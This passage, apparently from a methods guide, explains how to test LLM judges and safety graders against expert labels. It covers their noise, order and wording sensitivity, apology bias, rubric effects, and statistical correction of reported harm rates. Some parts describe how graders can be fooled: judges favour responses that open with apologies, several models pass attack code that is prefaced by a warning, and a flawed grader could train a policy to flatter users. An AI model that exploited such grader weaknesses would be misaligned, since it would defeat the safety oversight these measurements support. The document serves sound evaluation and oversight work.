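Much of this variation comes from sampling the judge's words at random, and setting the sampling temperature to 0 reduces it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation to temperature, depending on the judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language-model judges which of two responses was safer. At temperature 0, GPT-4 Turbo still changed 5.7% of its verdicts between runs. The changes mostly cancelled out, and no judge's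 overall win rates moved by more than one percentage point. Variation this small matters little when reporting a win rate, but it can change which responses a filter keeps.

Averaging several runs reduces independent noise. If two runs of a grader correlate at c, averaging k runs multiplies the grader's correlation with the reference by √(k/(1 + (k − 1)c)). With c = 0.5, four runs raise a correlation of 0.60 to 0.76. The evaluator should measure agreement using the same number of runs that the grader will average in use. More runs won't correct a grader that is consistently too harsh, and *LLM Judges as Raters* found that harshness hardly changed with temperature.

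Pairwise verdicts also vary with the order of the responses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that order could shift a model's win rate by up to 29 percentage points, with some judges favouring the first response and others the second. The usual remedy is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

The wording of the instructions is harder to control because the same instruction can be written in so many ways. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same items with two differently worded instructions, and repeated each instruction to measure ordinary noise. One pair of instructions asked whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". Among judges that were consistent enough to test, rewording reduced agreement by 3 to 6 percentage points more than repetition did on three yes/no or either/or tasks, and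 by 18 points more when rating summaries from 1 to 5. Llama 3 8B gave identical ratings whenever an instruction was repeated, so a test that only repeated the prompt would have made it look perfectly reliable, but only 67% of its ratings stayed the same when the instruction was reworded. A weakness of the study is that nobody independently checked that the paired instructions meant the same thing.

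*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tests judges that read records of AI agents at work and decide whether each agent followed a written safety policy. Three annotators had to agree that a rewritten policy had the same meaning as the original. The table shows how many more verdicts changed after a rewrite than after a simple rerun.

| Judge | Changed between reruns | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved to the front |
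|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

In Weng and colleagues' test, replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32–71% of verdicts, nearly all in the right direction. This result doesn't support their conclusion that judges respond about equally to real and meaningless changes in a policy. They also criticise GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model tested, because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases with an equivalent policy. The likely cause is ordinary noise, since the model changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than after a rerun.

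The policy changed which judges were most affected by wording. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected under the first policy and the most affected under a second. An evaluator therefore needs to test the exact rubric the grader will use, with a few equivalent rewrites, and include the variation between rewrites in the reported uncertainty. Reversing a few criteria is also a useful check, because the verdicts should reverse too. In the medical conversations tested in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), they reversed in only 16.8% of cases for one set of responses and 32.2% for another.

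Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No scoring function can reproduce all three verdicts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looks for such circles by having a judge compare three models' answers to the same instruction in every pairing. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that rewriting the prompt doesn't help much, citing an attempt with six templates.

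Scoring each response separately and comparing the scores rules out circular verdicts (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), but it isn't necessarily better than comparing responses directly. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges gave more accurate verdicts, but also more circular ones, when they reasoned step by step before comparing two responses. If a grader compares responses directly, the evaluator should measure its accuracy on pairs and report how many triples are circular, instead of converting the verdicts to scores and computing a distance.

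### Wording that affects safety verdicts

A grader can agree with experts for the wrong reason. Suppose 95% of safe responses contain the word "sorry" and 5% of unsafe ones do. A program that labels a response safe whenever it contains "sorry" then agrees with the experts 95% of the time. Its agreement will fall sharply if the next model refuses without apologising, or apologises and then gives the harmful answer.

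Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether language-model judges have this problem. They collected 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts about self-harm, misinformation, toxic language, sexual content and child sexual abuse material. They then altered the responses in ways that should not affect safety, either by adding an apology at the start, a fake source, or a closing offer of further help, or by having a language model make the response longer without adding information.

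In the first test, each judge compared a response with an altered copy of itself, so the right answer was always a tie. A score of 100 means the judge always chose the altered copy, and −100 means it always chose the original. The second test was closer to normal use. Judges compared responses from two models, and the researchers measured how much a model's win rate changed when they altered all its responses. The table shows the results for apologies and for the order of the responses. For order, a negative number means the judge favoured the second response.

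| Judge | Agreement with people | Apology, compared with own copy | Apology, change in win rate | Order, change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 66 | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | 46 | 4 | −16 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 83 | 13 | −15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 97 | 15 | −4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | 67 | 10 | −29 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | 1 | 13 |

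The first test exaggerates the practical effect, because an apology can easily decide between two otherwise identical responses. But a change of 10 to 15 points in a win rate can reverse a comparison between two models. Of the other changes, longer wording and closing offers moved win rates by at most 2 points, and fake sources lowered them by up to 8.

A judge's agreement with people did not predict how much apologies would affect it. Command R Plus was hardly affected by apologies, yet it had the joint lowest agreement. The agreement figures may be slightly low because the annotators were encouraged to choose the better response when two were equally safe, while the judges were told to declare a tie.

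These models are from 2024, so the numbers don't describe current judges, but the method still works and needs no expert labels. An evaluator can add an apology to a few hundred responses, score both versions and report the average change, which should be close to 0. The test should cover phrases that are common in safe responses and any habits of the model under review. The sample for the comparison with experts should include unsafe responses that apologise and safe ones that don't.

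Combining judges helps if their biases differ. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took a majority vote of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because the last two favour responses in opposite positions. The vote was much less sensitive to the alterations than most single judges and agreed with people 70% of the time, but apologies and response order still affected it. They also suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, instead of which response is safer.

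### Scores on uneven scales

The Pearson distance treats equal differences in score as equally important, so it can penalize a grader that only uses the scale differently from the reference. If the reference scores five responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a generous grader scores them 1, 4, 4.7, 4.9 and 5, both rank the responses in the same order, but the distance is 0.28. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulates several such distortions, including judges that crowd their scores at the top, bottom or middle of the scale.

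Yes/no references cause a bigger problem. For a grader with continuous scores, *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models* gives the correlation as:

ρ = √(p(1 − p)) × (mean score of "yes" outputs − mean score of "no" outputs) / standard deviation of all scores

Here p is the share of outputs that the reference labels "yes". If the grader's scores follow a normal distribution, their correlation with the labels can't reach 1, even when every harmful output scores above every harmless one, because the scores vary among outputs with the same label.

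| Share of harmful outputs | Correlation of a perfect grader | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.60 |

At 1%, a perfect grader looks almost unrelated to the reference. Comparing distances from two data sets could also make a grader seem to have become worse when harmful outputs had only become rarer. With yes/no labels, a better measure is how often a random harmful output scores above a random harmless one, which is 100% for all three rows.

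For scores on a longer scale, the evaluator can fit an increasing curve that maps the grader's scores to the reference scores on half of the data, then compute the distance on the other half with and without the curve. If the curve removes most of the distance, the disagreement is mainly about scale. That is harmless for best-of-N, but the developer has to apply the curve to the grader's scores before using them as training rewards. No curve can recover differences between responses that all received the top score, so if half the reference scores are 5 out of 5, the experts need a finer scale or harder prompts.

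### Conversations and agent runs

Treating a response as a single action works if nothing happens after it. In a conversation the user replies, and in an agent run tools return results, so the model's choices affect its later inputs. A shift that was harmless for single responses can then become harmful.

Suppose a chatbot can answer a user's first message honestly or with flattery. The grader gives the same scores as the reference, except that it adds 10 to the score of the chatbot's second reply whenever the first was flattering.

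| First reply | Reference, first + second reply | Grader, first + second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7 + 8 = 15 | 7 + 8 = 15 |
| Flattering | 8 + 3 = 11 | 8 + 13 = 21 |

If the evaluator treats each conversation so far as a separate prompt and centres the scores within it, the extra 10 disappears and agreement is perfect. But a policy trained on the grader's total will learn to flatter. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt is harmless only because the policy can't choose its prompt, and here it can choose whether to flatter. If the grader also subtracted 10 from the flattering first reply, the extra 10 would be potential shaping and therefore harmless.

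The solution is to score whole conversations and centre the scores by opening message, which the policy doesn't control. This requires several conversations from each opening and a grader that takes the full conversation as input. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT models, scores each message together with everything before it to detect a user's growing dependence on the chatbot, which may not be visible in any single reply. An evaluator who scores messages this way still has to add up the scores for each conversation before centring them.

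Real users can't restart a conversation ten times, so a language model usually has to play the user in the repeated conversations. This simulated user is a transition model like the one in DARD and has the same weakness. If it never becomes upset or insistent, the comparison will miss any disagreement about how to respond to people who do. Comparing simulated conversations with a sample of real ones is a good way to find such gaps.

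Coverage also gets worse with every turn. If a system picks the best of 16 replies at each of five turns, K for the whole conversation can be as high as 16⁵, or about a million, compared with 16 for a single reply. The limit on the loss is then useless, even when the distance is extremely small.

For agent runs, the evaluator must also decide what the grader should see. A grader that receives only the final message can't tell whether the agent deleted files along the way. Weng and colleagues gave their judges the full record and asked for a single verdict, and they point out that judging each step or only the final answer could produce different results. When measuring agreement, the evaluator should therefore give the grader the same input it will have in use, and always give the reference the full record. The evaluator must also reset files, accounts and tools to the same starting state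 before each repeated run. Otherwise, centring mixes differences between the agent's decisions with differences between the tasks.

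## Testing a safety grader against trusted labels

Safety evaluations often report the share of a model's responses that are harmful, usually as estimated by a grader. Harmful responses are rare in ordinary use, so mislabeling even a small fraction of the harmless ones can badly distort the estimate. The evaluator therefore has to compare the grader's labels with expert labels and correct the reported share for the grader's errors.

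### Define the behaviour and write the rubric

The definition should be narrow enough that two strangers would apply it the same way. "Gives practical help with financial fraud, whatever warnings come with it" is better than "unsafe", because it makes clear that a response giving such help counts even if it opens with a disclaimer. The evaluator also decides which population the result will describe and whether to label single replies or whole conversations.

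The rubric turns this definition into instructions, a scale and some borderline examples. The experts and the grader should work from the same rubric, because otherwise a difference in instructions will look like an error by the grader.

For safety, a good rubric can help more than reasoning does. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had three small Qwen 3 models choose the better of two responses on the safety part of RewardBench. A rubric raised the accuracy of the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, from 84% to 95%, while reasoning before the verdict raised it only to 88%. The rubric lowered the accuracy of the smallest, with 0.6 billion, from 48% to 44%, so a rubric only helps a model that can follow it. Their main comparison doesn't combine reasoning with the rubric, which would be the natural choice in practice.

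Adding detail to a rubric automatically is riskier. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND (2026) compared five ways of building a grader. For safety, they used 596 responses from HarmBench, a benchmark that tests whether language models will carry out harmful requests. Three people had marked each response 0 or 1, and the sum of their marks was the reference score. The table gives the average error as a share of this 0–3 scale for the four methods they used on HarmBench.

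| Model | Original rubric | Split into weighted criteria | Rewritten by a language model | Prompt optimised by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.524 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.436 | 0.116 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.437 | 0.153 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.437 | 0.149 |

The benchmark authors' original rubric was the most accurate with every model. Prometheus, an older open model built for grading, had an error of 0.346 with that rubric. Four of the five models had nearly the same error as each other with the rewritten rubric, which suggests a common fault, such as a mismatch of scales, rather than four separate misreadings. The experiment is therefore good evidence for trying the original rubric first, but weaker evidence that rewriting a rubric always reduces accuracy.

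The reference labels also limit what these errors mean. A score of 2 records only that two out of three people saw harm, although Dev and colleagues read the middle scores as partial successes in getting harmful behaviour. A grader that gives such a response a 3 gets an error of 0.33 even if the majority was right. An average error doesn't show whether a grader misses harm or raises false alarms, so nobody can work out a harm rate from it.

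A grader may also depend on one style of rubric. Lim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Reliable to Expressive*, tested this on 520 human-labelled prompt-response pairs about financial risks, 208 safe and 312 unsafe. They used the same pairs with three different rubric criteria: whether the response carries out a harmful behaviour, whether it violates a policy, and whether it helps an attacker reach a malicious financial goal.

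| Grader | Accuracy, harmful behaviour | Accuracy, policy violation | Accuracy, financial goal | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 75.0% | 59.6% | 84.2% | 24.6 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 65.2% | 87.3% | 63.7% | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.1% | 85.2% | 92.9% | 7.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 91.0% | 92.2% | 92.3% | 1.4 |
| Lim and colleagues' grader | 94.2% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 0.8 |

The first two are specialised safety classifiers, and they varied far more than the general-purpose models in the table. Lim and colleagues first trained their own grader on a fixed rubric, then gradually added rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written for individual examples. Mixing in the generated rubrics from the start made the grader less accurate and less stable than using the fixed rubric alone. The gradual method's result comes from one training run on one subject area.

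A grader can report different harm rates under two rubrics even when its accuracy is nearly the same. The accuracy and recall figures imply that the grader wrongly flagged about 3.7% of safe responses under the first rubric and 6.3% under the third. If 2% of responses were harmful, it would report a harm rate of 5.5% with the first rubric and 8.1% with the third, although its accuracy differs by less than one point. The evaluator therefore has to settle on a rubric before measuring the grader's error rates, and measure them again whenever the rubric changes.

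### Collect blind reference labels

The labellers should not see the grader's verdict, the name of the model that wrote the response, or each other's labels. Seeing the verdict can sway a labeller in borderline cases, which raises agreement without making the grader any better.

When harmful responses are rare, a random sample may contain too few of them to measure precisely how many the grader catches. If 2% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 harmful ones, and an estimate that the grader catches 80% of harmful responses has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. With 100 harmful examples, the margin is about 8 points. Evaluators therefore often oversample responses that are likely to be harmful, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

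Leaving out the sampling weights can make a grader look almost perfect. Suppose a grader flags 454 of 10,000 responses, and experts label all of these plus a sample of 454 from the 9,546 it passed. They find 160 harmful responses among those it flagged and 2 among those it passed, so the grader appears to have caught 160 of 162, or 99%. But each labeled response that it passed represents about 21 such responses, so the grader missed about 40 harmful responses and caught about 80%.

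### Measure how well the labellers agree

At least two people should label the same responses independently, and the evaluator should calculate their agreement before they discuss any differences. If agreement is low, the usual remedy is to clarify the rubric and label a fresh batch. Agreement between experts also gives a standard for judging the grader, and OpenAI used it this way for its medical test, HealthBench. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1's grades matched doctors' assessments about as well as doctors matched each other.

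Anthropic researchers released Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a tool that generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour and measures how often and how severely it occurs. They report that its results correlate strongly with their hand-made labels and reliably separate ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones. This is good evidence that the tool can rank models by a behaviour, but a strong correlation does not show that the reported frequency is right.

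An agreement figure also doesn't reveal why two graders disagree. One may be consistently stricter, or both may be erratic. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, separate these causes with a regression. For scores from 1 to 10, the simplest version that also compares two language models is:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

Here φ is an unobserved quality score, and cutpoints divide it into the ten marks. "Grader" is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for the human, and "model" is +1 for language model A and −1 for B. If β₁ is negative, the automated grader is stricter than the human. If β₂ is positive, model A gets better marks than B after adjusting for the difference in strictness between graders. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each coefficient instead of a single estimate.

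Further terms can show whether a grader is unusually generous to one model, to one question or to longer responses. In one example from Dubois and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between two or more raters, was below zero, meaning that agreement was worse than chance. But the terms for particular questions were close to zero, and the human marks were consistently higher. When they removed this constant difference and recalculated alpha, it rose substantially, because the graders had mostly been judging the same way on different scales.

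An evaluator who finds this pattern can adjust the threshold or the prompt. If the marks are erratic instead, the evaluator needs a clearer rubric or more raters. The examples in *Skewed Score* all use simulated data, so they show how the method works but are not evidence of how real graders behave.

### Set the threshold on separate data

A grader that returns a score needs a threshold above which a response counts as harmful. The evaluator should choose this threshold on one set of labelled responses and measure the error rates on another set with different prompts. If the evaluator tries 20 thresholds and five wordings of the grader's instructions on the same labels, the best result will be partly due to luck.

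Tuning data also have to resemble the real task. In the RAND study, the program that optimised the prompt learned from examples that language models had written and scored. Dev and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to these examples, which would explain how GPT-4.1's error on real HarmBench responses could rise from 0.098 to 0.469.

### Compare the verdicts

Suppose 2% of a model's 10,000 responses are harmful. The grader flags 80% of the harmful responses (its *sensitivity*) and passes 97% of the harmless ones (its *specificity*).

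| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 160 | 294 | 454 |
| Grader passes | 40 | 9,506 | 9,546 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 4.54% of responses as harmful, more than twice the true harm rate. Its accuracy is 96.7%, lower than the 98% that a grader would get by never flagging anything. Its *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful, is 160/454, or 35%, so about two out of three flagged responses are false alarms.

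Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for agreement by chance. If the grader flagged 4.54% of responses at random, it would agree with the experts on 0.0454 × 0.02 + 0.9546 × 0.98 = 93.6% of them. Kappa is therefore (96.7 − 93.6)/(100 − 93.6), which is 0.47 when calculated from the unrounded inputs.

Precision and kappa both depend heavily on how common harm is. If half the responses were harmful and the grader were just as good, precision would be 96% and kappa 0.77. Precision and kappa from a balanced benchmark therefore can't be compared with those from ordinary use. Sensitivity and specificity can be, as long as both settings contain the same kinds of harmful and harmless responses. An evaluator should report these two figures first, with the number of labels behind each.

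### Correct the reported rate

The reported rate is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

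In the example, this is (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0154/0.77 = 2%, the correct value. But if the evaluator believes that specificity is 96%, the result is 0.0054/0.76, or 0.7%, so an error of one percentage point in specificity lowers the estimate by almost two thirds. At 95%, the result is negative, which is impossible for a rate.

Most of the flags are false alarms, so a small change in the assumed number of false alarms greatly changes the estimated number of real cases. An error in sensitivity matters much less. If the evaluator assumes 70% sensitivity instead of 80%, the corrected rate is 2.3%.

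*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows how large this error becomes for rarer content. At a true rate of 0.1%, a grader that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other content reports a rate about 90% too high. According to the paper, the correction also goes wrong if the items that are hardest to label also count most, for example because many people see them. In that case, the error rates must be weighted averages too.

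*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, applies the correction to a classifier that decided whether pairs of review comments were similar. On labelled pairs, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar ones (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8% specificity). The researchers used these figures to correct the rates for 65,704 pairs, setting the corrected rate to zero whenever the reported rate was below 3.2%.

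They calculated intervals by resampling whole papers and drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity each time. This is the right approach because treating the two error rates as exact would make the intervals far too narrow. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, specificity has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the correction would be nearly useless for estimating a rate of 2%.

### Decide how to use the expert labels

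Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate. Write θ for the true rate, p for the reported rate, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity. If the grader scores n responses and the experts label m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless ones, the variance is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

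The three terms in the numerator come from the sample of graded responses, the estimate of specificity and the estimate of sensitivity. When harm is rare, θ² is tiny, so the labels on harmless responses matter most. In the example, minimising the variance requires labelling about 21 harmless responses for every harmful one. Lee and colleagues also offer a simpler approximation for the best split, but it assumes that q₀ and q₁ are both close to 1, and here it gives a ratio of only 8 to 1.

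With 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful labels, the corrected rate is 2% with a margin of 1.5 percentage points. Experts who ignored the grader and labelled 1,100 randomly chosen responses would get a margin of only 0.8 points. Lee and colleagues give a condition for when the grader is worth using. To meet it in this example, specificity would have to be just over 99%. For a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity, both have to exceed about 85% even in the most favourable case, when half the responses are positive.

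None of seven language-model judges met the condition on preference votes from Chatbot Arena, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark. The correction still removed most of the bias. In simulations, intervals from uncorrected rates almost never contained the true value, while corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

There are better ways to use a mediocre grader if the experts can label responses from the population of interest. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the experts' own rate on a random sample and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's rates on the full data and on that sample. Its refined version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a factor λ, which is close to zero for a poor grader:

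estimated rate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all responses − grader's rate on the sample)

In the example, the best λ is about 0.35. Another option is to label all 454 flagged responses and a random 646 of the others, then weight the two groups by their sizes. The table shows approximate margins for the same 1,100 labels.

| How the evaluator uses the labels | Margin, in percentage points |
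|---|---|
| Estimate sensitivity and specificity, then correct the grader's rate | 1.5 |
| Label a random sample and ignore the grader | 0.8 |
| Label a random sample and apply PPI++ | 0.7 |
| Label every flagged response and a sample of the rest | 0.5 |

The grader is thus most useful here for finding responses that experts should read. The first method has the advantage that its labels can come from other data. Lee and colleagues show that the method stays correct when the true rate differs between the labelled data and the new data, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A team could then label one set of responses and use it to correct many later rates without further expert work.

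The threshold also affects the margin. Suppose a higher threshold lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to 99.5%. The grader then misses 40% of harmful responses, but the margin of the corrected rate falls from 1.5 to 0.9 points. The team might reasonably use a low threshold for blocking responses and a high one for measuring the rate.

A grader that reports almost no harm needs separate treatment because it may be missing harm that is there. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge of customer-transaction agents that detected only about a fifth of known kinds of defect, and in one case reported none. If such a judge flags none of 300 responses, the rate at which it flags responses could still be as high as 1%. If it catches only one defect in five, the true defect rate could then be as high as 5%, even if it never raises a false alarm.

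*Catching One in Five* goes too far, though, in concluding that any rate above zero from such a judge must be an undercount. That is true only if false alarms are very rare, and the study didn't measure them. If the true rate were 2%, a judge with 20% sensitivity and 97% specificity would report 3.3%.

### What a reward distance adds

A small distance between a grader and a reference doesn't guarantee a correct rate. The Pearson distance ignores constant shifts, so a grader that scores every response one point too low is at distance 0 from the reference, yet it misses every harmful response within one point of the threshold.

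The same problem arises with yes/no verdicts. The grader in the example has a correlation of 0.52 with the experts, which gives a distance of 0.49. A grader that flags far fewer responses, with a sensitivity of 35% and a specificity of 99.8%, has the same distance. When 2% of responses are harmful, the first grader flags 4.5% of all responses and the second flags 0.9%. An evaluator who knows only the distance can't tell whether the reported rate is too high or too low.

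A distance becomes useful when the experts score severity. Suppose they rate harm from 0 to 10, and 5 or more counts as harmful.

| | Scores for six responses | Harmful responses caught | Distance from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10 | | |
| Grader A | 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 10 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |
| Grader B | 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.58 |

Graders A and B give the same rate and have the same sensitivity and specificity. But A misses a borderline case, while B misses the worst response in the set, and only the distance reflects this difference. The evaluator should calculate the distance without centring the scores, since a 10 is supposed to mean the same thing on every prompt, and report it next to the error rates.

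### When the reference makes mistakes

Expert scores contain errors too. Suppose one rater's scores have a *reliability* of 0.8, which means that 80% of their variance reflects real differences between responses and the rest is random error. A grader that always gave the true score would then have a correlation of √0.8, or 0.89, with this rater, and its Pearson distance would be 0.23 instead of 0.

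Someone who expected a distance near 0 would wrongly reject the grader. If the grader's errors are independent of the rater's, dividing the observed correlation by 0.89 estimates the grader's correlation with the true scores, so an observed 0.80 becomes 0.89. Averaging three such raters raises the reliability to 0.92 and the limit on the observed correlation to 0.96.

A grader can exceed the limit by making the same mistakes as the raters. A reward model trained on the raters' earlier labels may do this, and some of its high agreement would then come from shared errors.

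When harms are rare, even a few wrong labels can distort a grader's measured sensitivity. Suppose the experts recognise all 200 harmful responses in the example but also mark 1% of the 9,800 harmless ones as harmful. The reference set then has 298 responses labelled harmful. A perfect grader flags only the 200 that are actually harmful, so its sensitivity appears to be 67%.

Experts would correct many of these labels if they reviewed the disagreements again. But if they review only the disagreements, every correction brings the reference labels closer to the grader's, and errors that both made remain undetected. The experts should also review a random sample of the responses on which expert and grader agreed, without knowing which responses were agreements and which were disagreements.

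When expert labels are too expensive, a stronger language model can serve as the reference. The triangle inequality then limits the grader's distance from the experts to at most its distance from the reference model plus the reference model's distance from the experts. If these two distances are 0.2 and 0.1, the grader is at most 0.3 from the experts. By the formula for the Pearson distance, its correlation with them is at least 1 − 2 × 0.3² = 0.82.

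Both distances must come from the same outputs with the same weights, so a team that compared the reference model with experts on last year's responses can't add that distance to one measured on this year's. If the distances are estimates, the team should add the upper ends of their confidence intervals rather than the estimates themselves.

A small distance between two models does not by itself show that either is accurate, because they may share a weakness. In Lim and colleagues' study, all four general-purpose models passed a response that began with a warning and then gave nearly complete code for an attack on a bank's login system. Each model would have looked reliable on that response if another had been the reference. Gleave and colleagues suggest that when no ground truth is available, a larger group of reward models that agree is more likely to be correct, since several methods reached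 a similar result. This is reasonable if the models' errors are independent, but less so for language models with similar training data.

### Repeat the test when the model changes

Suppose the developer releases a new version with the same true harm rate of 2%. It discusses dangerous subjects more openly without giving harmful help, and the grader's specificity on its responses falls to 95%. The reported rate rises from 4.5% to 6.5%. Correcting the new rate with the old specificity gives an estimated harm rate of 4.5%, so the new version wrongly appears more than twice as harmful as the old one.

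The reduction in labelling that Lee and colleagues describe, from labelling once and correcting many rates, therefore depends on how stable the error rates are between models. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using answers by two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions with known solutions. Two other models judged whether each answer was correct. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. "Shared correction" applies one set of error rates to both models, while PPI++ uses separate labels for each.

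| Subject and judge | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made every comparison worse than no correction. In biology, its estimated difference was clearly in the wrong direction, and the 95% intervals excluded the true difference. PPI++ got the direction of the biology difference right but greatly overstated its size.

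Fiedler recommends checking *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, separately for each model. J is also the denominator of the correction, so a low value magnifies any mistake. In biology, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's, a clear sign that its error rates differed between the two models. In maths, the values were 0.64 and 0.67, which did not differ significantly, but the shared correction still produced a false difference of almost 6 points. Similar values of J are therefore not enough to justify reusing old error rates, particularly when the two models are close. The safety grader in the example has a J of 0.77, so the correction would magnify its errors much less than those in biology.

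The regression of Dubois and colleagues can test for such changes by including a term for each combination of grader and model. They suggest that an effect within about ±0.18 on the log-odds scale can be ignored in practice. That limit is too generous for rare harms, because a shift of 0.18 would raise the false-alarm rate from 3.0% to 3.6% and the corrected harm rate from 2.0% to 2.7%.

Detecting a change in specificity takes many labels. With 1,000 harmless responses from each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.7 percentage points, so a fall from 97% to 95% would barely be detectable. A team that can't collect that many labels for every release should publish the uncorrected rate with a range for the true rate. If specificity on the new version's responses could be anywhere from 96% to 98%, a reported rate of 4.54% corresponds to a true rate between 0.7% and 3.3%.

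## Checking whether agreement predicts results in use

Teams measure agreement because they expect graders that agree better with the reference to give better results. Two earlier tests partly support this. In random environments, the better distances correlated with regret at 0.8 to 0.9, and in Point Maze, EPIC distances separated good reward models from bad ones. But the first test assumed perfectly trained policies, and the second covered only a few reward functions. Tests with more graders and ordinary training have had mixed results.

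### Distances and benchmark results

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, a policy trains on it, and the language model revises the code based on the results. For four such systems, the researchers took the best reward function from each of five rounds and measured its EPIC distance from the benchmark's own reward function, which the language model was never shown. They repeated this ten times on each of ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and four movement tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each comparison used 1,024 transitions from a policy that already did the task well.

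| | Meta-World | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the written reward functions | 0.2–0.3 | 0.3–0.45 |
| Distance of random reward functions | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Rank correlation between distance and benchmark score | −0.08 | +0.08 |

The written reward functions were much closer to the reference than chance, but the closer ones did not train better policies. On single tasks, the correlation between closeness and policy performance went as high as 0.4 and as low as −0.4. Revising the code didn't bring it closer to the reference. On Meta-World, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in 1 of 40 combinations of system and task, and rose in 10.

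Several features of this test make a low correlation likely. Each reward function was the best of its round, so the test left out most of the bad ones that might have been detected using a distance. The transitions came only from competent policies, and in Point Maze such transitions did not reveal the flaw in Mirage at all. EPIC also ignores shaping, which affects how much a policy learns in limited training. Finally, the benchmark scored policies by a different standard from the reference reward. On Meta-World, the benchmark score is the share of runs in which the robot succeeds, while the reference reward also gives points for reaching and grasping.

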